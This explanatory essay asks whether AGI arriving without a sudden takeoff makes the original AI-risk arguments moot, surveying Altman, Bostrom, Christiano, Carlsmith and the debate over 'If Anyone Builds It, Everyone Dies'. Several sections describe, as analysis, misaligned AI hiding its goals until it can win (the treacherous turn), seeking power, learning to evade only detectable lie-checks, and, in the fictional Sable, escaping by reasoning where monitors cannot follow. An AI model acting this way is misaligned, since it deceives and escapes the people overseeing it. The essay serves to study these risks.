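# Whether AGI arriving without a dramatic takeoff makes the original safety concerns moot

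## What does it mean to say that AGI could arrive without a takeoff?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people across most intellectual work. Much of the early writing on the dangers of AI assumed that such a system would soon surpass human level. It would improve itself, or its makers would use it to build something better, and people would soon face a machine far more capable than themselves, with no second chance to correct mistakes in its design. Writers on the subject call this passage from roughly human-level to far superhuman AI a takeoff. Some AI company leaders now expect a calmer transition, which raises the question of whether the older safety concerns still apply.

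Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, described a calm arrival of AGI in an interview at the New York Times's DealBook Summit on 4 December 2024. According to Heath's report for The Verge, *Sam Altman lowers the bar for AGI*, he guessed that AGI would come sooner than most people think and would "matter much less". He said that many of the safety concerns OpenAI and others had raised "actually don't come at the AGI moment". In his account, someone builds AGI, growth speeds up, and "the world mostly goes on in mostly the same way", followed by "a long continuation from what we call AGI to what we call superintelligence". Superintelligence here means AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every intellectual task.

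In the full remark, Altman moved the concerns to a later point and did not call them mistaken. McKay read him the same way at the time in *OpenAI's Altman*, as placing the most dangerous challenges after AGI. Altman similarly said of the economy that, because of "inertia in society", perhaps little would change in the first couple of years, and then perhaps a lot. He has not sounded relaxed since. The day before OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, he told Axios (2026) that the next generation of models would be "sobering for everybody".

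Altman's separation of AGI from danger may partly reflect a change of vocabulary. Heath observed that OpenAI's leaders now seemed to use "superintelligence" for what they used to call AGI. In 2023 OpenAI had written that AGI would bring serious risk of misuse, as Beebom's *Sam Altman Downplays AGI Risks; Now Warns About Superintelligence* pointed out. If the company has since applied the word AGI to a less capable system, the danger still arises at the same level of capability as before. Heath also noted that OpenAI had a commercial reason to set a low bar for AGI, because its agreement with Microsoft at the time offered it a way out of sharing profits once it declared AGI. This possible motive doesn't settle whether the forecast is right.

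### AGI, superintelligence and takeoff

Definitions of AGI differ enough to change the answer to almost any question about it. The New York Times's page for the DealBook Summit recording *Sam Altman on the Future of A.I. and Society* (2024) describes AGI as a machine that can do anything the human brain can do. A system that lacks even one of those abilities fails that standard. OpenAI's 2018 charter, quoted in Boston 25 News' *Big companies are starting to mention smarter-than-human AI in their filings*, defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This standard is easier to meet in that it covers only most paid work, but harder in that the system has to outperform people with little supervision. Superintelligence is also used loosely. Meta's annual report for investors, filed in 2026, describes it as surpassing human intelligence,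 which some would say of a system that others would call AGI.

"Takeoff" can refer to growth in AI's influence or in its capability. AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, uses the first sense, describing takeoff as AI going from a small source of influence in the world to an overwhelming one. The second sense is the passage from human-level AI to superintelligence. Either could happen without the other. A superintelligence that its developer kept inside a laboratory would have almost no influence on the world outside, and a very large number of human-level systems could acquire overwhelming influence with no superintelligence among them.

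Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), which set the terms of much of this debate, sorts takeoffs by duration. In AI Impacts' summary, a fast takeoff lasts minutes to days, a moderate one months or years, and a slow one decades or centuries. Altman's "long continuation" from AGI to superintelligence would be moderate on this scale rather than slow. Shortly before the DealBook interview, he had said that superintelligence could arrive in "a few thousand days", and three thousand days is a little over eight years. He expected AGI to come within that period, so the continuation would be shorter than the full period.

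### Five things that "dramatic" can mean

People who say that AGI will come without drama may be denying any of five different things.

| What is at issue | Dramatic | Undramatic |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Superintelligence follows AGI within days or weeks | The passage takes decades |
| Jumps between systems | One new system is far more capable than its predecessor | Each system is a little better than the last |
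| Concentration in one project | One developer, or its AI, pulls so far ahead that it could overpower everyone else | Several developers stay close together |
| AI-driven feedback | AI does the research that produces better AI, and each gain speeds up the next | Human researchers go on setting the pace |
| Visible social change | Output, jobs and institutions change abruptly | Daily life changes little, or a little at a time |

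These can occur separately, but stories about AI often combine them, which makes it easy to treat denying one as denying all. Progress without large jumps, known in the literature as continuous progress, can still be fast. A developer that released a slightly better system every week would cover ten steps in under three months. Feedback, or recursive self-improvement, need not put one project in front if several developers have it at once. Concentration can also happen without a jump. A developer with a small lead and a slightly higher rate of improvement will in time be far ahead, perhaps far enough for what Bostrom called a decisive strategic advantage, a position from which it or its AI could disempower everyone else.

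Altman's remark bears on two rows of the table. He expected little visible social change at first, and he used the word "long" to make a modest claim about speed. The remark does not rule out feedback, jumps, or concentration. Someone could accept it and still expect an intelligence explosion, in which AI improves AI at an accelerating rate, a few years after AGI.

### How fast is a slow takeoff?

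The best-known precise definition of a slow takeoff uses economic growth. Paul Christiano, who researches AI alignment (getting AI systems to pursue what their developers or users intend), proposed calling a takeoff slow if the world economy completes a doubling over four years before it first doubles within one year. AI Impacts reproduces this definition along with a companion condition, that an eight-year doubling should come before a two-year one.

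Output that doubles in *n* years at a constant rate grows by 2^(1/*n*) − 1 a year, which is about 9% for eight years, 19% for four, 41% for two, and 100% for one. The world economy has lately grown by roughly 3% a year, a rate at which it doubles in about 23 years. Even a slow takeoff in Christiano's sense therefore includes four years of growth at about six times the recent rate, faster than any large national economy has sustained. The definition doesn't require a pause between the four-year doubling and the one-year doubling, so the economy could quadruple within about five years of the start of its first clearly abnormal growth.

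Christiano's slow takeoff also differs from Altman's calm arrival, although the two are described in similar terms. In *Arguments about fast takeoff*, Christiano says he disagrees with people who expect a fast takeoff mostly about what happens before anyone builds powerful AGI. He expects weaker systems to have radically transformed the world by then, whereas in Altman's account AGI arrives and the world has mostly not changed. The earlier changes Christiano expects would give governments and companies warning. If the economy stays quiet until some time after AGI arrives and output then surges, the surge may well count as fast by Christiano's test.

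The post *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* shows how a slow takeoff could look fast even if the technology never leaps. It divides the economy into a part driven by AI and the rest. If the AI part starts very small and grows much faster than the rest, it hardly affects total output until the two are nearly equal, and soon afterwards it dominates. A commenter on the post gave a numerical example, which assumes that AI substitutes perfectly for human work, so total output is human output plus AI output. Human output is set at 1, and AI output triples every year. Total output first doubles within a year when AI output rises from 1 to 3, taking the total from 2 to 4. Four years before that year began, AI output was 1/81 and the total was about 1.01, so the economy had almost doubled over those four years. Ordinary growth in human output would complete that doubling, so the takeoff only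 just counts as slow.

At a higher growth rate, the same smooth curve in AI output produces a fast takeoff by Christiano's definition. If AI output rises tenfold each year, total output first doubles within a year when AI output goes from 0.125 to 1.25, which takes the total from 1.125 to 2.25. In the previous four years, the economy had grown by only about an eighth, plus any growth in human output, well short of doubling. The example assumes that AI can substitute perfectly for human work, which is a strong assumption. In practice, the tasks that AI cannot do would hold total output back for a time. Still, the example shows that slow economic growth is weak evidence of slow technical progress.

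Growth is an indirect measure of danger. An AI system, or a group of people controlling one, could become impossible to dislodge while economic output is still growing at 3% a year. Christiano uses output because he expects it to move together with AI's other effects, including military advantage. Someone who expects the military or political effects to come first has little reason to find the economic figures reassuring.

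### Four readings of "moot"

A court calls a case moot when a ruling would no longer make a practical difference. Someone who calls a safety concern moot could mean at least four different things, and each calls for a different response.

The strongest claim is that the original concern was false. It rested on a premise, such as one system leaping past human control overnight, and without that premise no danger is left. If so, there is no reason to keep spending money on the precaution. A much weaker claim, which Altman makes in his full remark, is that the danger is real but will come from systems more capable than the first AGI, so the safety work has to continue but there is more time to do it. The concern may also be smaller, because gradual progress gives developers warnings and practice, which lower the chance of disaster or limit the damage without removing either. Finally, the concern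 may have changed form. The fear that one machine would seize control might give way to a fear that people will hand over control piece by piece to many machines, in which case safeguards designed for the old danger could miss the new one.

Only a false concern is moot in the court's sense. The most obvious evidence, a period of calm after AGI, cannot distinguish a false concern from a postponed one, because people who hold either view expect the calm. Telling them apart requires checking what level of capability, and which of the five kinds of drama, the argument behind each concern depends on. For example, a quiet economy is not a reason to drop a concern that depends only on a system being able to deceive its overseers.

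### Has AGI arrived?

Informed people disagree in late 2026 about whether AGI exists, and therefore about whether the calm has begun. The company OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era", according to Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026). Three days after the launch, Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, posted that "AGI has arrived". Huang has an interest in the matter, because OpenAI trained Astra on more than 100,000 of Nvidia's processors and 400,000 more were on the way, as Revell (2026) reported in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*. TechRadar's *Jensen Huang once again declares that ‘AGI has arrived’* added that not long before he had dismissed the term as effectively meaningless.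 Altman has likewise called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term".

The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) begins by noting that neither Brockman nor Huang defined AGI or gave a test for it. The society, which runs the field's research conference, also states that no generally accepted test exists.

Brockman leaned particularly on a result from ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar interactive games in which an AI system has to work out the rules and the goal without instructions. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, by ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark, reports two scores for the same model, obtained with different harnesses, the software that connects a model to the games. Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness, which ARC Prize uses for all developers and which let Astra carry forward only the notes it chose to keep. It scored 99.9% with a harness that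 preserved its hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condensed long sessions. This second harness used what Buntz (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter*, describes as an OpenAI-specific adapter. The lower score is the appropriate one for comparing Astra with other companies' models. The higher score is a better guide to what Astra can do with tools fitted to it, and in that test it used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels.

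ARC Prize nevertheless wrote of Astra that "we are not claiming that it is AGI". In OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize did call the model a "meaningful step change". But the games have fixed rules and definite goals, which most human work lacks. Astra's other results are also uneven. AGI Society lists 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, which contains research-level mathematics problems, but 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests computer use, and 57.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests command-line work.

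Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the industry's claims, objected on the day of Huang's post. According to Diario TI's *Jensen Huang afirma que Astra de OpenAI marca la llegada*, he argued that Huang had offered neither a definition nor adequate evidence. He estimated that Astra might meet one or two of the ten criteria he had drawn up with the policy researcher Miles Brundage, who had agreed with him that meeting eight would be strong evidence of generality. The criteria are their own and Marcus did the scoring, but he had at least committed to a standard in advance. Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales applied a stricter standard, which requires AGI to have all human cognitive capabilities. He told Information Age he was confident that an eight-year-old can do some trivial things that Astra cannot. Rebecca Johnson of the University of Sydney thought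 there was no stable definition by which to judge the claim.

The answer is closer to yes under a narrower definition. Ethan Mollick, who studies the use of AI at work, asked whether a newer model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, was as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks that can be done with a computer. In One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, he answered "almost", because the model still fell well behind people in important parts of many tasks. He noted that his definition leaves out the physical world, dealings with other people and most actual jobs. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, is more sceptical even about computer work. He uses data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally to argue that AI handles much shorter tasks in real research than the benchmark trends imply, though he had little comparable data from Anthropic.

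By November the argument had moved from AGI to superintelligence. On the 20th an Anthropic researcher, Levent Alpöge, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous open problem about prime numbers, and two days later Elon Musk declared that superintelligence had arrived. El Cronista's *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI* notes that Musk named no model and offered no specific evidence. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, answered that no car can yet drive itself in all conditions, while most 17-year-olds learn to drive in about 20 hours. The two men were measuring different things. Even a sound proof would show superhuman ability in only one field, and LeCun's example concerns physical skills, which Mollick's definition of AGI leaves out.

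By late 2026, AGI had not arrived under definitions that require it to do everything a person can. Under definitions limited to expert work at a computer, it was close or, to a generous judge, already present. If one sides with Huang, the first half of Altman's forecast has held up well so far. Of 515 large American companies, 437 mentioned AI in their annual reports filed in 2026, but only Meta used the terms AGI or superintelligence, according to Boston 25 News. Roytburg (2026), in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*, described financial markets as unmoved by the declaration. Economists told her that expectations of explosive growth should affect real interest rates, since people who expect to be much richer soon have less reason to save. But interest rates reflect what investors expect of growth, and investors may be wrong, or they may be right about growth while the danger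 comes from something else. And if Marcus is right, AGI has yet to arrive, so the calm of 2026 does not test what Altman said about its arrival.

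## Which of the original safety arguments needed a sudden takeoff?

Only some parts of the classic argument that advanced AI could bring catastrophe depend on AI improving suddenly. The argument developed over about fifty years. Its main sources, which each added a different part, are a 1965 article by the mathematician I. J. Good, a 2008 debate between the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, and Bostrom's *Superintelligence*.

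Good's article, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, contributed the idea of feedback. He imagined a machine that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one such activity, this machine could design better machines than people can, and those could design even better ones. Good called the result an intelligence explosion. He thought people would not need to invent anything else, provided the machine was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. His reasoning leaves open how long each round of design would take and how many laboratories would take part.

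Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about those points. Yudkowsky had founded the Singularity Institute in 2000 to build safe advanced AI, according to the history *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*. He soon came to see the technology as a threat, and the organisation became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). *More Was Possible*, Clara Collier's 2025 review of his latest book, summarises the argument he had worked out by 2008, in which an AI that is better than people at AI research keeps improving itself until it exceeds all of humanity together in every mental ability. Hanson replied that useful knowledge mostly comes in small pieces, which many groups discover and then trade or copy. He expected machine intelligence to speed up the whole economy, perhaps enormously, without one project leaving the rest behind. They disagreed at least as much about whether one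 project would pull far ahead as about how fast progress would be.

Bostrom combined these ideas with claims about what a superintelligence would want. The first superintelligence might gain a decisive strategic advantage. Its goals could be almost anything, and almost any goal would give it reason to acquire resources and stop people from interfering. If it understood its position, it would behave well while it was weak and turn on its makers once it was strong, which Bostrom called the treacherous turn. Takeoff speed mattered most to whether the first superintelligence would gain a decisive advantage. Bostrom thought a fast takeoff would probably leave a single project in the lead, while a slow one would more likely leave several.

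Some later versions of the argument don't mention takeoff. *Is the argument that AI is an xrisk valid?*, a post introducing a philosophy paper, reduces the case to two premises. The first is that superintelligence is possible and would be out of human control, and the second is that nearly any level of intelligence can go with nearly any goal. The first premise assumes the loss of control, whereas Bostrom had argued for it partly from the takeoff. A reader who doubts the takeoff still needs another reason to think control would fail.

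### The argument premise by premise

| Premise | Does it need a sudden takeoff? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| AI can far surpass people | No | What machines can ultimately do does not depend on how long people take to build them |
| A highly intelligent system could have almost any goal | No | The claim is about which minds are possible |
| Power is useful for most goals | No | It applies to any system that plans ahead |
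| Developers cannot read or reliably set the goals of the systems they train | No | It describes present methods, though slower progress leaves more time to improve them |
| A system with bad goals will hide them until it can win | Partly | Hiding takes only an understanding of the situation, but without a jump, weaker systems should try it first and get caught |
| One project or system gains a decisive lead | Mostly | Rivals drop out of contention when the takeoff is short compared with the leader's head start |
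| Nobody has time to notice mistakes and correct them | Yes | A gradual takeoff provides that time |

Criticism of the premises about goals and power has little to do with speed. In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, Sharadin points out that Bostrom's argument about power needs an account of what it is to "promote" a goal, and examines whether any existing philosophical account will work. If none does, the premise is doubtful however quickly superintelligence arrives.

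The premise about opaque systems is newer than the rest. Developers of a large language model set up a structure of billions of numbers, which a training process adjusts until the model performs well. Kraus (2025) explains in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* that engineers can read ordinary software line by line, but nobody can look at 500 billion numbers and tell what behaviour they produce. In 2006 Yudkowsky expected programmers to write AI by hand. According to Collier, he argued at the time that an AI's values would change suddenly and drastically as it improved itself into a superintelligence. His reason for expecting bad goals was closely tied to a takeoff, unlike the present reason. Collier finds it suspicious that the conclusion stayed the same when the technology changed so much. She also notes that current models learn from human writing, which carries human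 values. That is a fair objection to the claim that their goals will be alien, but it would apply equally to fast and slow takeoffs.

Whether a developer's lead is decisive depends on how long the lead is compared with the takeoff. Suppose one developer is six months ahead of the next and both follow the same path at the same pace. If reaching superintelligence takes two weeks, the leader finishes more than five months before its rival starts. If it takes ten years, the rival has covered nine and a half years of the path when the leader finishes. A small lead can still grow into a decisive one during a slow takeoff, but anyone who argues this has to explain why it would grow, and competitors and governments have years to respond.

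Adamczewski (2019), in *A shift in arguments for AI risk*, identified three steps in *Superintelligence* that depend on a jump in one system's capabilities: that the system gains a decisive advantage, that developers cannot solve alignment by trial and error, and that a treacherous turn is likely. The last dependence is the least obvious, because an AI can lie without a jump. But if progress is smooth, less capable systems with the same bad goals should exist first, and some of them should lie clumsily enough for people to notice. The jump was Bostrom's reason for thinking that this might never happen.

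### How the argument lost its jump

By the late 2010s, several prominent researchers still worried about AI but no longer relied on a sudden jump in its capabilities. In Adamczewski's account, Christiano and Katja Grace, who founded AI Impacts, argued that even without such a jump, human values will gradually lose their influence over events if people deploy advanced AI widely before solving alignment. They left open whether this would count as an existential catastrophe.

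A summary in the comments on Adamczewski's post explains why this version doesn't need a sudden jump. A decisive strategic advantage depends on the gap between the most capable AI and the next most capable, while the loss of human influence depends on the gap between AI systems in general and people. Many evenly matched AI systems could pull ahead of people without any of them pulling ahead of the others.

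Other writers moved further from the original case, warning that people might misuse AI, that it might make war between great powers more likely, or that competition might erode things people value. Adamczewski judged that these dangers don't depend crucially on a discontinuity, but that they would rarely be existential in scale. The newer arguments were also generally less detailed than Bostrom's.

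Ben Garfinkel, who worked with Adamczewski and Bostrom at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, went further and asked whether the classic case for AI risk holds without a sudden jump in capabilities. In the podcast interview *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments* (Lempel, Wiblin and Harris, 2020), he described a "brain in a box" scenario, in which one very capable general system appears in a world that AI has otherwise changed little. If progress is smoother, he argued, people should see AI systems developing the wrong goals well before the results are catastrophic. They would presumably stop building systems that kept failing in this way, and they would have plenty of warning and time to work on a solution.

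Garfinkel's objection is serious because he grants that AI systems may turn out misaligned and still expects things to go reasonably well. But his argument depends on people recognising the failures as misalignment and either stopping or finding a real remedy.

### Carlsmith's case without a takeoff

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) reworks the argument so that it doesn't assume any particular kind of takeoff. It concerns AI systems that outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring real power, such as scientific research, engineering, strategy or persuasion. These systems also make and carry out plans, using a reasonably accurate model of what gaining and keeping power over people would achieve. A system could meet this description and still fall well short of superintelligence.

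His argument has six premises, each conditional on the ones before it:

1. By 2070, people will be able to build such systems at an affordable cost.
2. They will have strong incentives to do so.
3. Systems that never seek power in unintended ways will be much harder to build than systems that sometimes would but look good enough to deploy.
4. Some deployed systems will seek power and together do great damage, on the order of more than a trillion dollars.
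5. This will grow until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power.
6. That outcome will be an existential catastrophe, meaning the destruction of humanity's long-term potential.

None of these premises mentions speed. A gradual takeoff matters mostly for the fifth, because it affects whether people can contain a system that has started to misbehave. Carlsmith put the overall probability at about 5%, and raised it to more than 10% a year later. His estimate is a product of conditional probabilities, so halving the fifth would halve the total, from 5% to 2.5% on his original figure. In terms of the four readings of "moot", a slow takeoff would make this concern smaller but not false.

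Carlsmith lists five features of a takeoff that people often treat as necessary for the danger: speed, discontinuity, concentration in one project, an intelligence explosion, and recursive self-improvement, which he defines narrowly as one particular system repeatedly improving itself. These largely match the five kinds of drama and, like them, can occur separately. The feedback behind an intelligence explosion could also weaken and stop, so anyone who predicts an explosion has to explain why it wouldn't. Carlsmith accepts that each feature can make an important difference, but he argues that serious risk can arise without any of them.

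Much of Carlsmith's reasoning answers Garfinkel's expectation that people will notice problems and respond. Carlsmith uses "warning shot" to mean a case where people catch a fairly weak AI system seeking power. He agrees that smoother progress should produce more warning shots and leave more time to learn from them. But people may see a problem without being able to solve it. If developers penalise a model for lying, they may teach it to avoid only the lies they can detect, which improves its behaviour without changing its goals.

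Warnings may also become rarer as AI systems become more capable, even if developers have fixed nothing, because a more capable system is better at predicting which attempts people would catch. Developers could easily mistake the lack of warnings for success. Carlsmith adds that the period of open misbehaviour might be very short even when capability grows gradually. Understanding the benefits of power is closely related to understanding the consequences of getting caught, so a system may develop the second soon after the first.

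Some people will press on despite the warnings. They may think the risk is lower than others do, or accept it for the sake of profit or national advantage, and their progress puts pressure on more careful developers to keep up. Carlsmith compares this with climate change. Scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896 and had begun to form a consensus by the 1980s, yet the problem kept growing. This is only one example of decades of warning failing to produce an adequate response, and Carlsmith notes important differences, including that the harm from AI might be more immediate and easier to attribute.

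Carlsmith also argues that humanity could lose power without any single AI system dominating the world. Many competing systems could collectively determine what happens to humans, much as humans do for chimpanzees even though no one person rules over them. He thinks the human position would be tenuous if nearly all the most capable systems sought power in unintended ways while driving most of the world's scientific and economic growth.

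That condition is demanding because most of the leading systems have to be misaligned at once, whereas in the old scenario one was enough. It is more plausible if developers share training methods, since they may then share mistakes, but a long takeoff also gives them more chances to find a shared mistake. Carlsmith himself says that human efforts at correction might well be enough, and that seizing power is difficult even for very capable systems, which would face better defences than those of 2021. His report shows that the danger does not logically require a sudden takeoff, but it is much less help in estimating how large the danger would be in a gradual one.

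### Is it suspicious to keep the conclusion and change the argument?

Critics of the field ask why anyone needed new arguments if the old ones were sound. They see this history as a bad sign, because people who reach a conclusion first and then look for reasons will often replace a failed argument with another for the same conclusion. On this view, dropping the assumption of a sudden takeoff should have reduced concern about AI, and the fact that it didn't suggests that the concern never came from the arguments.

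Carlsmith replies that the basic thought has been fairly constant, at least for him and many people he knows. That thought is that advanced artificial agents would be very powerful and might have reasons to disempower people if their goals were wrong. He never regarded claims about a discontinuous or concentrated takeoff as essential to it. The post *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* traces part of the apparent shift to people confusing discontinuous progress with fast progress. A writer can consistently stop expecting discontinuous progress but still expect fast progress, and so keep any part of the old argument that needed only speed.

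A commenter on *A shift in arguments for AI risk* suggested that the community had also widened since 2010 to include people who were already worried mainly about misuse. If so, the field's arguments changed partly because its membership did, and few individuals may have changed their reasons. Another commenter thought that many people who relied on the jump had always considered it less likely than not, but prepared for it because the stakes were so high.

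These replies show how someone could honestly keep worrying, but that person ought to be less confident than before, because the argument has lost one of its supports. The stated probabilities roughly fit this pattern. Kraus reports that Yudkowsky once told a journalist that the journalist had a 99.5% chance of dying at the hands of AI. Carlsmith's revised figure, for a somewhat different event, was above 10%. The people who gave up the jump have mostly changed their conclusion too, from expecting catastrophe to thinking it possible. The charge applies more strongly to anyone who drops the jump but still treats disaster as nearly certain.

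### The dispute over *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*

Critics brought that charge against Yudkowsky himself in September 2025, when he and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The book argues that if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like current methods and understanding, everyone on Earth will die. Collier, who shares their worry about superintelligent AI but not their certainty, complained in her review that the book barely mentions the intelligence explosion. In the first published version of the review, she called the intelligence explosion "load-bearing for everything that follows".

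In *Contra Collier on IABIED*, Harms (2025), who works at MIRI, tested that claim against the book's main points, as summarized by another reviewer. The first four are that machines can surpass people, that AI minds are opaque and nobody knows how to give them reliable values, that training an AI to be nice does not ensure that it will be, and that nearly any AI will want power. Harms concluded that all four hold whether progress is fast or slow. Only the fifth, that people get a single chance, seemed like it might depend on an intelligence explosion, and he argued that it does not.

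Harms also noted that the authors had designed their fictional takeover to avoid the assumption. Their AI, Sable, cannot improve itself much until after humanity has lost control. He also objected to treating an intelligence explosion as the opposite of steady progress. The scenario *AI 2027* extended existing trends and still arrived at an explosion.

In a reply under Harms's post, Clara Collier agreed that her wording had been too extreme and made a narrower claim, that the book's scenario needs "a pretty radical discontinuity" between the first AGI and earlier systems. She pointed to the story itself, in which Sable thinks for sixteen hours overnight and comes up with a workable plan to escape. If Sable's new abilities were only stronger versions of what earlier models could do, she asked, why would studying those models teach people nothing about containing it?

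She also questioned whether any misaligned superintelligence could take over the world. She argued that there is a wide range of abilities at which AI would outperform human experts but still be unable to overthrow humanity alone, and that the outcome within that range would depend on how people and other AI systems responded. Biologists had told her that the engineering in such stories would need many slow physical experiments. Kraus reached a similar view of the book a few months later. He thought its sharp division between AI weak enough to study and AI strong enough to kill everyone might assume a jump that he considered far from certain.

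Defenders of the book answered that Sable was not such a jump. One commenter under Collier's reply pointed out that earlier models in the story had already thought about avoiding retraining, and that Sable differed from them by three technical advances of a kind that real developers make between generations. Rob Bensinger (2025), in *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, added that the overnight run was based on o3, an OpenAI model that had recently made a large gain on an earlier ARC-AGI benchmark. He wrote that gains of that size form fairly smooth curves when viewed on a larger scale.

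A different commenter gave a better version of Collier's point. During the night, Sable starts to reason in a form that its developer's monitoring tools cannot follow, which is a sudden change even if its ability grows smoothly. But the same commenter observed that an update could scramble a model's reasoning, and so defeat the monitoring, without making the model more capable. Oversight can therefore fail abruptly even if capability never jumps. The five kinds of drama leave out this possibility because the technical ones cover only what AI systems can do.

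*What the discontinuity is, if not FOOM?*, a post that collects reviewers' doubts on this subject, quotes William MacAskill, a philosopher who works on the long-term future, as saying that sudden, large leaps in intelligence now look unlikely. In the same passage, he allows that AI might still go from automating AI research to true superintelligence within months or years. He objected that the book skips the period between roughly human-level AI and strong superintelligence, when people could use large amounts of AI labour to help align each new generation.

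Bensinger took this to mean that MacAskill was confident the companies had the problem under control. MacAskill corrected him at length, saying that he expects "massive acceleration" and regards it as the key challenge. His best guess was that fully automating AI research would produce three to five years of progress, at current rates, in a single year. He gave a much larger explosion a probability of 10% to 20%, and put existential risk from AI at between 1% and 10%, depending on the definition. He and Fin Moorhouse had argued in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that even without feedback in AI software, AI that can stand in for human researchers might produce a century of technological progress in a decade. MacAskill therefore rejects the idea of a sudden jump but still expects rapid progress, and he still thinks that preventing AI takeover deserves a large and varied effort.

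Bensinger denied that the book's argument depends on whether progress is continuous. He thought slower progress would help about as much as driving off a 200-foot cliff instead of a 2,000-foot one. He also said that its authors consider present safety research insufficient, not irrelevant as is commonly thought, because tests on an AI that cannot take over are an unreliable guide to one that can. MacAskill replied that this still leaves the question of how anyone could be so confident that all the work people do, including work with the help of near-human AI, will be insufficient.

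Collier was right to withdraw her original claim. As Harms argues, most of the book's premises hold without an intelligence explosion, just as most of Bostrom's do. Collier's narrower claim is partly right. Yudkowsky and Soares need some reason to think that everything people learn from weaker systems will fall short, and a radical jump would be one. But AI could also become able to take over while its abilities grew smoothly, and its behaviour might change once it could. That possibility makes earlier tests less reassuring, though it does not show that they will mislead.

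*I enjoyed most of IABIED* distinguishes two claims in the book it reviews. The book often says that everyone dies if someone builds superintelligence with techniques like today's, but it sometimes drops the condition about techniques. The narrower claim could be true however slowly AI improves. The broader claim also requires that nobody finds adequate techniques before superintelligence arrives, which is harder to assert with confidence the longer superintelligence takes to arrive. The claim that misaligned AI could disempower humanity therefore never required a sudden takeoff, but a sudden takeoff was one of the main reasons for believing that it almost certainly would.

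## Why might gradual progress make AGI less dangerous?

If AI improves in small steps, people can study each system before they build a more capable one, and they can correct mistakes while the consequences are still small. OpenAI adopted this reasoning as its stated approach in 2025. In *How we think about safety and alignment*, the company wrote that it used to picture AGI as a single moment when AI would go from solving toy problems to changing the world, but now saw the first AGI as "just one point along a series of systems of increasing usefulness".

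If AGI will be one system in a series, developers can best prepare for the next system by learning from the current one. Experience with today's systems would teach them little if AGI arrived in a jump, and they could only rehearse by treating weak systems as if they were dangerous. Under a policy it calls iterative deployment, OpenAI therefore releases a system, watches how people use and misuse it, and applies the lessons to the next one. The company argued that gradual releases also give society time to adapt, so that deployment "aids rather than opposes safety".

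Learning from each generation of AI systems lowers the chance of a failure in the next, but the damage from a failure grows as systems become more powerful. Suppose that with each generation, the chance of a serious failure halves and the damage it would do doubles. The expected harm, which is the chance multiplied by the damage, then stays the same. Iterative deployment makes AI safer over time only if the chance of failure falls faster than the potential damage grows, and only if no single failure is too large to recover from.

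OpenAI still listed human misuse, misaligned AI and social disruption as possible failures, with consequences up to "irrecoverable loss of human thriving". It expected the world after AGI to differ from today's more than today's differs from that of the 1500s. That is hard to reconcile with Altman's forecast that the world would mostly go on as before, unless he meant only the first few years. The company also warned against assuming that present training methods produce "alignment by default", because lessons from earlier models might not carry over to new ones. If a future model's risks outweighed its benefits, OpenAI might limit it to trusted users, or keep it private and release only tools the model had made. Of the four readings of "moot", this position fits the one in which gradual progress reduces the danger.

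### The dispute over GPT-2

In 2019, OpenAI announced the language model GPT-2 but at first declined to release it in full, for fear of malicious use. The company now cites this as an example of how expecting AGI to arrive in a sudden jump led it to treat a model with more caution than its apparent power warranted.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, draws a different lesson in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*. Critics at the time wanted OpenAI to publish the whole model immediately, although it could do things no earlier model could and nobody knew what malicious users would do with it. Malicious users ended up doing little with it. But OpenAI could find that out safely only while it could still switch the model off, and it would have lost that ability by publishing the model for anyone to copy. Mowshowitz thinks iterative deployment worked as it should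 in this case, and that the worry looks silly only in hindsight.

He has the stronger argument. The harmless outcome shows that OpenAI overestimated the danger, but not that the delay was a mistake. The delay kept outsiders from using the model for some months, whereas a developer that publishes a harmful model cannot take it back. Gradual progress makes it easier to guess what the next system will do, but a developer that guesses wrong still needs a way to reverse the release.

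Mowshowitz's broader objection concerns what he calls phase changes, when existing safeguards stop working or no longer match the threat. He does not expect AI to go instantly from useless to self-improving, and he supports iterative deployment for present models. But he thinks several OpenAI releases were plausibly phase changes, including GPT-3, GPT-4 and o1, the company's first model to reason at length before answering. He worries more about later phase changes. A more capable system may defeat a safeguard and also do more harm once it has, so the two problems are likely to occur together.

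A smooth improvement could cause such a change by removing the need for human review. Suppose an organisation's AI system can make 10,000 decisions a day, but a person has to check each one and can manage only 50, so the organisation gets only 50 a day. If the next version is slightly more reliable, and that is just enough for the organisation to drop the check, the number rises to 10,000, none of them reviewed. This small improvement increases the system's influence two hundredfold. For this reason, Mowshowitz expects removing the last necessary human to matter a great deal.

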